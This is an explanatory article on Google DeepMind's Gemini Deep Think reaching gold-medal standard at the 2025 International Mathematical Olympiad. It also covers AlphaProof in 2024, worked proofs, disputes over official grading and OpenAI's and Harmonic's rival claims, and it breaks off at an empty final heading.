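# Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

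## The Olympiad's rules and the 2024 AlphaProof result

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries attempt six hard mathematical problems and write out full proofs. It began in 1959. AI developers now use it to test reasoning because the problems are new each year and hundreds of gifted students sit the same paper. Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 21 July that an advanced version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. That was the lowest score that earned a human contestant gold in 2025. AI systems do not receive medals, so a result at this level is usually called "gold-medal standard".

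A year earlier, two other Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold-medal threshold. They worked very differently from Deep Think and took far longer than students are allowed.

### The contest and its medals

Each country may send up to six contestants. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, they sit two papers on consecutive days, with four and a half hours to solve three problems in each, and may not bring books, calculators or computers. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), and none needs university mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won gold in 1987, described them in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* as "extremely hard questions that are accessible to schoolchildren".

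Every solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven. Many problems ask for a number or a set of numbers, but contestants must also prove that their answer is correct and that no other answer is.

The Jury, which consists of the national team leaders and a chair, sets the medal boundaries after the marking. Gold, silver and bronze medals must be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, and no more than half the contestants may receive a medal unless two thirds of the Jury agree. In both 2024 and 2025, slightly more than half received one. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) explains that since 2015 the Jury has voted on charts that show the number of medals but not the scores, which makes it harder for leaders to favour a boundary that suits their own team. The boundaries depend on the distribution of scores, so they are higher when the paper is easier. From 2016 to 2025,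 the gold cutoff ranged from 24 points in 2021 to 35 in 2025, according to the IMO's *Results*.

### How coordinators agree a mark

The Olympiad calls its grading process coordination and its graders coordinators. Evan Chen (2025), who coordinated one problem in 2024 and one in 2025, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, writing as vEnhance.

Chen's problem in 2024 concerned a snail named Turbo, who must cross a large grid with a hidden monster in almost every row. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. The coordinators first solved the problem themselves. Then, before seeing any student's paper, they had to write a marking scheme, which sets the points for each kind of partial progress. Luckily, they could describe every strategy that used the optimal number of attempts, so they knew roughly what a correct solution would look like. They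 awarded one point for each of two ideas that fell short of a full solution. Most scripts scored zero, one or seven points.

The scripts arrived on the afternoon of the second day, and Chen read them from about three until one in the morning, while each team's leaders separately read their own students' work. The two sides met the next day to agree on the marks. The leaders made the best honest case for their students, and the coordinators tried to treat every country alike. If the two sides cannot agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. Chen found the 2025 marking scheme for problem 3 severe, and the captain sometimes had to assure leaders that it really was that strict.

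Marking schemes are supposed to stay internal. Any competent mathematician can still recognise a complete and correct proof, but an outsider cannot know whether the coordinators would have taken one point or five off a proof with a gap. A few weeks before the 2025 contest, Myers (2025) argued that a proper test of AI proofs written in prose would need coordinators who had marked human attempts at the same problems. Myers also wanted the AI system itself to choose which of its attempts to submit, so that its developers could not pick the best of many.

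### Proofs in prose and proofs in code

Mathematicians normally write natural-language proofs, which use ordinary prose and symbols and are meant for another person to read. For example, this short proof shows that the sum of two even integers is even: if the integers are *a* and *b*, then *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m* for some integers *k* and *m*, so *a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which is even.

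A formal proof sets out the same argument in a programming language with exact rules. The best known such language among Olympiad enthusiasts is Lean, in which the statement and its proof might look like this:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha        -- a = k + k
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb        -- b = m + m
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩     -- a + b = (k + m) + (k + m)
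```

The first two lines are the statement, and the rest is the proof. Lean ignores the text after each pair of dashes, which is a comment for human readers. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof.

Prose and formal proofs both require human work, but at different stages. With a prose proof, nobody has to translate the problem first, but someone qualified has to read the proof, and language models are good at producing unsound arguments that look sound. A formal proof is checked automatically, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and an error in the translation can leave the system with a valid proof of the wrong statement. A problem can also be translated in more than one way, and *IMO Lean formalization conventions* warns of bias if each entrant in a contest writes its own version.

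Many Lean users assumed that a computer would have to work with formal proofs. In September 2019 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which took this approach (de Moura, 2019). Its proposed rules called for an AI system that would receive each problem in Lean and return a Lean proof that the checker could verify within ten minutes. The system would have the same time as a student, with no limit on computing power and no partial credit. Its developers would have to publish it as open-source software before the first day of the contest. A year later de Moura told Quanta Magazine that Lean would "probably get a zero" if it competed.

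Confidence in formal methods weakened well before any system came close to a medal. In January 2023, Daniel Selsam, a founder of the challenge, called them "the underdog" in a forum discussion that began with Lacker's *Current status?* (2020). He argued that formal systems needed a lot of hard human work that few people had a strong incentive to do, while systems that wrote prose would improve anyway as language models grew. Others in the discussion disagreed. Johan Commelin said ChatGPT had only strengthened his belief that a computer's proof needed formal verification. In July 2023, an IMO coordinator tried ChatGPT on the first problem of that year's paper and got nonsense.

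The challenge's openness requirement was separate from the question of whether proofs in prose could work. When Deep Think scored 35 points in 2025 without Lean, some forum members in Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025) suggested relaxing the rules. Buzzard, who sat on the challenge's committee, replied that its intent was "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods". By that standard, no one had yet won the challenge, which offered glory as its only prize.

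### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024

For the 2024 attempt, people translated the contest problems into formal language by hand, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof then worked on the algebra, number theory and combinatorics problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry problem.

AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm Google DeepMind had earlier used to master chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. AlphaProof's score depended on whether Lean accepted the proof, much as the score in chess depends on winning the game.

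This required far more formal problems than people had written, so Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The result was a large library of formal statements of varying difficulty. For several weeks before the contest, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of statements. It trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which let it attempt harder statements next. A faulty translation did less harm in training than it would in the contest, because AlphaProof could still try to disprove a false statement.

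AlphaProof kept training during the contest. When it could not solve a problem directly, it generated variations on the problem, tried to prove those, and learned from each success until it had a full solution to the original. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

This practice departs from a condition that Joseph Myers, a two-time gold medallist, had proposed for the Grand Challenge in Lacker's thread. Myers wrote that entrants should finish training before the contest so that their systems could not learn from somebody else's solution. AlphaProof did not finish training beforehand, but it was learning from variations it generated itself, with Lean checking its proofs, rather than from the leaked human solutions that the condition was meant to exclude.

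The translators did not give AlphaProof the answers. Problem 1 asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer *n*, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down to an integer. Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team confirmed in his thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024) that the Lean version left a blank for the answer, so AlphaProof had to propose "the even integers" and then prove it. Buzzard said that if the answer had been supplied, he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

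Lean users who read AlphaProof's proofs found them correct but very strange. Floris van Doorn pointed out that the solution to problem 2 opens with a proof by induction on the number 12, before introducing any variables. The whole argument takes place inside the first case, and the second case is trivial. Kim Morrison took the odd style as a sign that the system had learned mainly by interacting with Lean, and much less by reading human proofs. Human experts wrote the explanatory comments in the published versions.

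AlphaGeometry 2 used a narrower language, designed only for geometry, in which *AB* = *CD* is written "cong a b c d". *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to a diagram and deduces every fact it can. If that does not reach the goal, a language model generates an extra point to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again. On the 2024 problem, the useful point was *E*, which formed a right angle with *A* and *B* and created several pairs of similar triangles. The system solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version.

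Without the extra points, the engine solved 16 of 50 formal problems drawn from the contests of 2000 to 2024. The full system solved 42, slightly more than Chervonyi and colleagues calculated for an average gold medallist. The system's language also limited which problems it could attempt. It could not express problems with inequalities, for example, and its first version could not have expressed the 2024 problem, which involves a sum of angles.

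The two systems together solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof solved three, including problem 6, the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It failed to solve either combinatorics problem, one of which was the problem about Turbo the snail. A Lean expert who worked on the published proofs said in Wieser's thread that combinatorics is very hard for people to formalise too, so the weakness may have come partly from the Lean language and not only from the search.

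Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Myers, who had chaired the problem selection committee, scored the solutions under the IMO's rules. They gave full marks to each of the four, for a total of 28 points. The scoring was not part of the IMO's coordination process, but there was little to dispute because Lean had already checked AlphaProof's reasoning. They still had to judge whether the formal statements matched the original problems, which Myers was well placed to do. Gowers said that one of the program's constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

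The more serious reservation is the time the systems took. They solved one problem, evidently the geometry one, within minutes, but needed up to three days for the others. Three days is sixteen times the length of a contest session, in which students have to attempt three problems. Buzzard congratulated the team but wrote in Wieser's thread that the students would no doubt have solved far more problems with three days for each. The result showed that a machine could find proofs at this level, but not that it could do so under contest conditions. It also fell outside the Grand Challenge's rules on time and open software.

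Google DeepMind also tested an experimental system built on Gemini on the same problems. It worked in natural language, so the problems did not have to be translated into a formal language. The company said the results "showed great promise" but gave no score.

### What the cutoffs do to the labels

Set side by side, the official figures from the IMO show how much the colour of a medal depends on the year.

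| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 609 | 630 |
| Gold cutoff (medals) | 29 (58) | 35 (72) |
| Silver cutoff (medals) | 22 (123) | 28 (104) |
| Bronze cutoff (medals) | 16 (145) | 19 (145) |
| Google DeepMind's score | 28 | 35 |

The 2024 score of 28 points was the highest possible silver that year. It would have earned gold in 2015, 2017 or 2021, but only the lowest possible silver in 2025. Deep Think's 35 points would have cleared the 2024 gold cutoff by six. They exactly met the 2025 cutoff, so losing one point on any of the five solved problems would have meant a second silver.

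The 2025 gold cutoff was the highest in twenty years because the paper was unusual, with five problems that Chen judged "surprisingly accessible" and a sixth he called "brutal". Forty-five contestants tied on the cutoff of 35 points, and raising it by one point would have reduced the number of golds from 72 to 27. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows that three British contestants reached 35 with full marks on problems 1 to 5 and nothing on problem 6. Deep Think received the same marks on each problem.

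## What Google DeepMind disclosed and what its proofs show

Google DeepMind's 2025 system worked entirely in ordinary language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the system read the official problem texts and wrote its proofs in prose within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. Its method was closer to that of the company's experimental 2024 Gemini system than to AlphaProof's.

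| | 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2025: Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Problems in formal languages | Official problem texts |
| Output | Formal proofs | Proofs in mathematical English |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within 4.5 hours |
| Human translation | Experts translated the problems, and translated the proofs back | None |
| Score | 28 | 35 |

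People still did a great deal of work, but they did it before the contest. Luong and Lockhart thank fifty experts for providing data and evaluations.

### The disclosed ingredients

Deep Think uses what the company calls parallel thinking, which means it explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. An ordinary reasoning model writes one long chain of thought, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. With parallel thinking, if one attempt finds a good construction and another proves that no better one exists, the final answer can use both. Luong and Lockhart do not explain how the system compares or merges its attempts.

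Google DeepMind also trained this version of Gemini with reinforcement learning, using data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Lean had scored AlphaProof's attempts but could not score attempts written in prose, so the company needed another way to score them. In its announcement, the company called its reinforcement learning techniques "novel" but did not describe them.

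The company gave Gemini access to a curated corpus of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Vinay Ramasesh, a Google DeepMind researcher, said that a Deep Think system without IMO problems or IMO-specific instructions could reach the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. The article does not specify who graded that system's proofs. Simon Willison noted on his weblog that the contest system used no tools and had no internet access.

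### What the company left out

In its announcement, Google DeepMind did not disclose how much computing power the system used. A time limit restricts how long a system runs, but not how much work it does. If a system followed a thousand lines of reasoning at once, a number chosen only for illustration, it would do 4,500 hours of reasoning in the four and a half hours a student gets.

It is also unclear how many complete solutions the system wrote for each problem and who chose between them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the system was allowed only one submission, but that submission could have been the best of many drafts. If the system made the choice, it met the condition that Myers had proposed before the contest, but if its developers did, their mathematical judgement contributed to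 the score.

The company did not publish the hints either. Advice such as "try small cases" would hardly be unfair, since students arrive with years of coaching, but a long list of techniques for each type of problem would be more like taking notes into the exam.

It is also unclear whether Gemini only learned from the corpus in training or could search it while solving the problems. Learning from it would be like studying past papers, as serious contestants do, but searching it would be like consulting books during the contest, which the rules forbid. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers a lighter version of the system, mentions the corpus in its description of the training data. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the contest version also used the corpus in training.

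### Problem 1: the sunny lines

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) gives the model's solutions to problems 1 to 5 in 13 pages. The document is public, so anyone who knows the necessary mathematics can check the proofs.

Problem 1 concerns a triangle made up of all points (*a*, *b*) where *a* and *b* are positive integers and *a* + *b* is at most *n* + 1, for a given whole number *n* of at least 3. Exactly *n* different lines must cover all these points. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line *x* + *y* = 0, the directions of the triangle's sides. Contestants had to find every possible number of sunny lines.

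When *n* = 3 there are six points, and three sunny lines can cover them:

- *y* = *x* covers (1, 1) and (2, 2).
- 2*x* + *y* = 5, with slope −2, covers (1, 3) and (2, 1).
- *x* + 2*y* = 5, with slope −1/2, covers (1, 2) and (3, 1).

In *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, Chen (2025) handles larger triangles by counting the points on the boundary. Each side has *n* points and each corner belongs to two sides, so the boundary has 3*n* − 3 points. A line that does not run along a side meets the boundary in at most two points. If none of the *n* lines ran along a side, they would cover at most 2*n* boundary points, which is fewer than 3*n* − 3 when *n* is at least 4. So at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves the same puzzle with *n* − 1 in place of *n*. The number of sunny lines stays the same, because a line along a side is never sunny.

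Repeating this step reduces every case to *n* = 3. If one of the three lines runs along a side, the other two must cover the remaining three points, so one of them passes through two of those points and is parallel to a side. The last line may be sunny or not, which gives zero or one sunny line. If no line runs along a side, each line must cover exactly two points, and the only way to do this is to join each corner to the middle of the opposite side. These are the three sunny lines listed above, so the possible numbers of sunny lines are 0, 1 and 3.

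Gemini instead removed all the non-sunny lines at once, starting with the vertical ones. The column *x* = *a* contains *n* + 1 − *a* points, and a non-vertical line can cover at most one of them. If the set has two vertical lines, for example, the other *n* − 2 lines are too few to cover either of the first two columns, which contain *n* and *n* − 1 points. The vertical lines must therefore be *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. By the same reasoning, the horizontal and diagonal lines must also be consecutive, starting from a side.

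The remaining points form a smaller triangle. Gemini shifted it to the original corner by subtracting the number of vertical lines from each *x* and the number of horizontal lines from each *y*. If *k* lines are sunny, this triangle has *k* points along each side, and the *k* sunny lines alone must cover it. Gemini used the same boundary count as Chen. For *k* of at least 3, 3*k* − 3 cannot exceed 2*k*, so *k* must be 3. Gemini checked the smaller values separately and ruled out *k* = 2.

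Epoch AI contrasts Gemini's "paragraphs of algebra" with the single sentence in which Chen reduces the problem to *n* = 3. It suggests that language models lack the spatial intuition to see that a triangle of points is still a triangle after one side is removed. The finished proof is weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be true. Chen's sentence depends on the boundary count just before it, and Gemini's argument also determines the position of every non-sunny line, which Chen's does not. Training that rewards rigour could also lead a model to spell out steps that a person would expect the reader to visualise.

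### Problems 2 and 3

In 2024, Google DeepMind needed a separate system with its own language for geometry. In 2025, Gemini solved the geometry question, problem 2, in prose, using trigonometry and vectors. The key step was adding a point that completes a parallelogram. Chen's solution relies mainly on angles but uses the same point.

Problem 3 asks about functions *f* that turn positive integers into positive integers and satisfy this condition for all *a* and *b*:

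```
f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a)
```

Contestants had to find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) is never more than *cn*. The answer is 4. Gemini's proof runs as follows:

1. Setting *b* = *a* shows that *f*(*a*) divides *a*ᵃ. For a prime *p*, this means that *f*(*p*) is either 1 or a power of *p*.
2. If *f*(*p*) is greater than 1, Fermat's little theorem (a standard result about remainders) shows that *f*(*b*) − *b* is a multiple of *p* for every *b*. If this happens for infinitely many primes, *f*(*b*) must always equal *b*, and *f*(*n*) is exactly *n*.
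3. Otherwise, 2 is the only prime for which *f*(*p*) can be greater than 1. It follows that every value of *f* is 1 or a power of 2.
4. For odd *n*, *f*(*n*) is 1. For even *n*, *f*(*n*) must divide 3ⁿ − 1. The highest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the highest power of 2 that divides *n*, so *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*.
5. The bound is the best possible. The function with *f*(4) = 16, *f*(*n*) = 2 for other even numbers and *f*(*n*) = 1 for odd numbers satisfies the condition, and 16 is four times 4.

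Chen's solution takes nearly the same route. It differs mainly in the third step, where Chen cites Dirichlet's theorem to show that a large prime with a suitable remainder exists. Gemini avoids the theorem by taking the product *M* of all primes *p* for which *f*(*p*) is greater than 1. Every other prime must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *M*. But if *M* is greater than 2, any prime factor of *M* − 1 breaks this rule, because it is not one of the primes in the product and, being smaller than *M*, leaves itself as the remainder. An experienced contestant could have written this neat argument.

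### Problem 6: the tiling that Gemini missed

In Problem 6, Matilda places rectangular tiles on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares. The tiles can't overlap, and every row and every column must have exactly one uncovered square. Contestants had to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

An obvious approach is to leave the squares on a diagonal uncovered and fill each side of it with strips. Each side needs 2,024 strips, which makes 4,048 tiles. A 4 by 4 grid shows why this is not the best arrangement. Below, dots are uncovered squares and each letter is one tile:

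```
Diagonal: 6 tiles      Better: 5 tiles

. A A A                A . B B
D . B B                A C C .
E E . C                . C C D
F F F .                E E . D
```

The second arrangement spreads out the uncovered squares so that a larger tile fits between them. The same idea saves far more tiles on a large grid. Since 2025 is 45 squared, the minimum is 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3 = 2,112, just over half the obvious answer.

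Proving that no arrangement does better is much harder. *Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which is to pick covered squares so that no tile can contain two of them and each therefore needs its own tile. The Erdős–Szekeres theorem helps to find enough of these squares. It guarantees that the uncovered squares include a rising sequence and a falling sequence whose lengths multiply to at least 2025. The two lengths therefore add up to at least 90, which gives the 2 × 45 in the answer.

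Only six contestants solved the problem, according to Wu and colleagues. Google DeepMind did not publish Gemini's attempt, so its error is unknown. Epoch AI infers from the absence of partial credit that no language model at the time even found the correct answer, 2,112.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) includes a later model's solution that scored zero. It relied on the claim that the columns could be rearranged to put all the uncovered squares on the diagonal without changing the number of tiles. This is false, because moving a column can cut a rectangle into pieces.

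In December 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had solved the problem with human guidance. GPT-5 first answered 4,048. When the researchers told it to check small cases with code, it found that a 4 by 4 grid needs only five tiles and dropped its formula. They then suggested looking at perfect squares, and it found 2,112. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the proof that no smaller number works. The suggestion about perfect squares was a substantial clue, so the exact wording of the hints given to Deep Think matters.

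By May 2026, the human guidance was no longer necessary. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 proposes steps, another checks them and a third decides when to abandon a plan. The system found and proved the answer in 8 hours and 18 minutes, after discarding two plans. Unlike students, it could run code, and it took nearly twice as long as a full contest session. The answer had also been public since July 2025, so it may have been in GPT-5.5's training data.

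### A broader test of the same system

The IMO's six problems are a small sample, but Deep Think's contest version has also been tested on a larger set. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested it on IMO-ProofBench, which has 60 problems that require full proofs. The 30 basic problems range from below IMO level to medium IMO difficulty. The 30 advanced problems form five complete IMO-style exams. Olympiad medallists wrote 18 of the advanced problems from scratch, and the other 12 are altered problems from the 2024 IMO and problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Human experts marked each proof out of seven.

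| Problems | Contest version | Version released to subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (30) | 89.0% | 83.8% |
| Advanced (30) | 65.7% | 37.6% |
| Advanced, newly written (18) | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Advanced, altered IMO 2024 (6) | 76.2% | 40.5% |
| Advanced, USAMO 2025 (6) | 69.0% | 52.4% |

The contest version's advanced score works out to an average of about 28 points out of 42 per paper, or about 26 on the newly written ones, well below the 35 it earned at the IMO. This is consistent with the view that the unusual 2025 paper suited it. Differences in difficulty and marking make any closer comparison unreliable.

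Google DeepMind also built this test and used it to guide the system's development. Luong and colleagues describe 170 internal systems that experts graded on the advanced problems during the IMO project. Even if Gemini never trained on the newly written problems, choosing between versions by their scores on a test tends to favour versions that happen to do well on that particular test. The 61.1% may therefore be somewhat inflated, but it is still useful evidence that the system could write proofs for problems that were not available online.

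### The version for subscribers

In August 2025, Google released a lighter version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, to its Ultra subscribers. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, this version was much faster than the contest version, which needed hours. Only a selected group of mathematicians and researchers received the contest version.

The subscriber version scored 60.7% on the 2025 IMO problems in single attempts, according to its model card. That is about 25 points, enough for bronze but not silver. On ProofBench, it scored close to the contest version on the basic problems but little more than half as high on the advanced ones. The contest version's extra hours of thinking probably explain part of this gap, but the company did not publish enough to separate their effect from that of differences in training.

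The model card also reports tests for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds to flag models that may be approaching those levels. The company ran its full set of tests because the model differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models.

The most serious result concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the critical level, at which a model could significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Fifteen experts tested the model on attack scenarios and estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. Outside testers found that its answers contained errors that only an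 expert would notice. The company released the model with extra safeguards, including filters on dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and the ability to disable abusive accounts.

In cybersecurity, the model met the alert threshold for assisting attacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but did not reach a critical level. It solved all 13 of the company's medium-difficulty hacking challenges but only 3 of 13 hard ones. The company also concluded that the model had not reached the critical levels for automating AI research or deceiving its overseers. The Decoder overstated the card's findings when it wrote that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas". The model had crossed alert thresholds, and whether it had reached the critical level for weapons was unresolved. The card contains no safety results for the slower and stronger contest version.

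## Who checked the answers, and the dispute over announcing them

Google DeepMind's 35 points are more credible than most scores that AI companies report, because IMO coordinators graded the proofs. But the evidence for the announcement's three claims varies. There is strong evidence that the proofs are correct. It is less clear whether coordinators marked them as they mark students' scripts, and the only evidence that the system wrote them under contest conditions is the company's own statement.

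OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier without using the IMO's graders. This led to arguments about whether OpenAI's gold-medal claim was legitimate and how soon AI companies should publicise their results after a contest for school students.

### Whether the proofs are correct

IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the score in a statement that Luong and Lockhart included in Google DeepMind's announcement. "We can confirm that Google DeepMind has reached the much-desired milestone," he wrote, adding that graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The company also said the IMO had confirmed that the answers were complete and correct.

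The proofs are public, so anyone can check them without relying on Dolinar. One reader who worked through both companies' solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 expected full marks for all of them. Critics, many of whom were mathematicians, also had good reason to look for errors in such a prominent result.

### What "officially graded" means

Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results, using the same criteria as for students. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called this "the first official gold-level performance grading for an AI system" in a post that Willison quoted. In a TechCrunch interview carried by BusinessGhana (2025), Luong said Google had worked with the organisers since the previous year and had wanted the president's approval before announcing anything.

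At least one grader disagreed. In *IMO 2025*, a blog post from 22 July 2025, a volunteer who had helped to set and mark the problems called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best". The grader objected that asking a couple of individual coordinators to check some proofs is very different from submitting them through a channel that the leaders of the coordination have endorsed. The grader also wrote that, at a dinner immediately after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company carrying laptops approached graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions "then and there".

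Someone who was apparently also a coordinator gave a similar account in an online discussion. This commenter reported seeing company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, and said a check on the spot would lack the confidential marking scheme, the leaders' arguments, and the discussions among coordinators that keep marks consistent. The commenter added that no formal agreement governed how AI companies took part. A company could keep a bad result to itself, whereas a student's zero on a problem is published. The two accounts may come from the same person.

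Neither account names the company whose staff had the laptops. The blog post describes it as a different company from the one that had announced its result within an hour of the medals, which the timing identifies as OpenAI. Several other companies had also tested models on the problems, so the story does not show how Google DeepMind got its marks.

These accounts can be reconciled. Google DeepMind claimed that coordinators used the same criteria as for students, which does not require the full coordination process. A few coordinators could have marked its proofs against the real marking schemes with Dolinar's approval, while most of the 91 knew nothing about it and saw only the people with laptops. Or there may have been only a few informal checks, and Dolinar endorsed the result afterwards. Settling the matter would require knowing who marked the proofs and when, whether they used the marking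 schemes, and whether the captain for each problem agreed with the marks. Google DeepMind included none of this in its announcement.

Weak evidence suggests that the marking came before the party. In Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) on the Lean forum, Junyan Xu translated a screenshot of a Chinese chat that someone had posted on X. One person in the chat asks whether DeepMind also got gold, and another answers yes. X numbers its posts chronologically, and this post's number dates it to the morning of the closing ceremony in Australia, about nine hours before OpenAI's announcement. The chat is only hearsay, and the person who answered may have known only the company's own estimate.

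The exact grading procedure probably made little difference to these proofs, because Gemini got full marks on five problems and zero on the other, leaving no partial credit to negotiate. But Gemini needed every point for gold, and even a small gap could have lost it points on problem 3, where Evan Chen found the marking scheme severe.

### What the IMO did not check

The IMO had explained the limits of its role in a closing-day statement on 19 July, which Xu quoted in the same thread. For the first time, the organisers had invited some AI companies to a fringe event, where the companies presented their work to students. The companies had also privately tested their models on that year's problems. Dolinar welcomed the progress but warned that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped the models, or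 whether anyone could reproduce the results.

The organisers must have written this warning before OpenAI published its result that evening, because their statement mentions another event "later this morning". The warning was therefore not a reaction to OpenAI's announcement.

Google DeepMind's announcement ends with a similar caution that the IMO's review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". The caution was there almost from the start, though possibly not in the first few hours. It appears in a copy of the announcement, by Luong and Lockhart, that a reader saved at 12:58 on 22 July, in an unspecified time zone. The company later lengthened the acknowledgements but left the caution unchanged.

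The IMO did not confirm that Gemini kept to the time limit or that nobody helped it. Google DeepMind's description of the time limit is also ambiguous. It mentioned only "the 4.5-hour competition time limit", which Xu took to mean that Gemini had spent a single session on the whole paper, but which could equally mean that Gemini kept to the limit in each of the two sessions students get. OpenAI said it had used two sessions.

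Several mathematicians thought these gaps made comparisons with students unreliable. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University, writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, compared the common practice of generating many drafts and submitting the best one to having several students work separately and hand in only the strongest solution. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist who won IMO gold as a child, imagined a team leader who gives hints, lets all six students work together, and quietly withdraws the team if they make no progress. A student who would normally struggle to win bronze might reliably reach gold under such rules.

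Kevin Buzzard had also worried about companies quietly withdrawing. In June, he wrote in Jiang's thread that nobody knew which companies would attempt the problems and then say nothing if they did badly. The IMO's closing-day statement did not name the companies that had tested their models, so outsiders can't tell how many tried and failed.

### OpenAI's three medallists

OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental reasoning model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said the model had read the official problems and written its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access. The company published the proofs the same day. The model did not produce a solution to problem 6, and Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, later confirmed in a post linked in Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) that it had scored zero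 on that problem.

The project had started only a few months earlier with a team of three, according to Scientific American (2025). The team used olympiad problems to train a model to think on its own for hours and write proofs, hoping this would also help with tasks that involve ambiguity and judgement. Brown said OpenAI had collected and curated high-quality mathematical data for training, but the model could not look anything up during the test. His account is clearer than Google DeepMind's statement that it gave Gemini "access" to a corpus of solutions.

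OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists to mark the proofs. Each marked every proof independently, and the company reported a score only once all three agreed. Joseph Myers, who was at the contest, did not think any of the 91 coordinators had been involved. Luong told TechCrunch that without the organisers' marking guideline, nobody could claim a gold-medal performance.

Luong was right that OpenAI's marks were not official. The medallists did not have the IMO's confidential schemes, and OpenAI had chosen and hired them. The proofs could still be correct, and mathematicians can read them just as they can read Gemini's. The terse writing was a harder problem, because OpenAI's proofs often leave out parts of sentences. Jiang skimmed some of them and found the mathematics quite clear, but another forum member couldn't understand them and thought the score would depend on "how charitable the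 grader is". Google DeepMind therefore had better evidence for its marks, but both companies asked the public to trust them about contest conditions.

### Proofs that a computer had checked

Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, instead published Lean proofs of the same five problems on 28 July. In principle, this removes the need for human graders, but Lean users in Meiburg's thread *Harmonic* (2025) still found plenty to question.

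Myers noticed that the problems given to the Lean prover already contained the answers. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, explained that a separate AI system had proposed each answer without passing on any of its reasoning. He said the company could not share more about how that system worked.

The proofs of problems 3 and 4 also used `native_decide`, a Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code. Lean normally checks every step with a small, carefully tested program, but this command requires users to trust the much larger compiler too. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and thought they were all correct. Achim said Harmonic rarely found errors with the command and could turn it off with little loss of performance. Myers then argued that a proof needing this kind of review is still an informal solution, however much of it is in code.

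### The order of events

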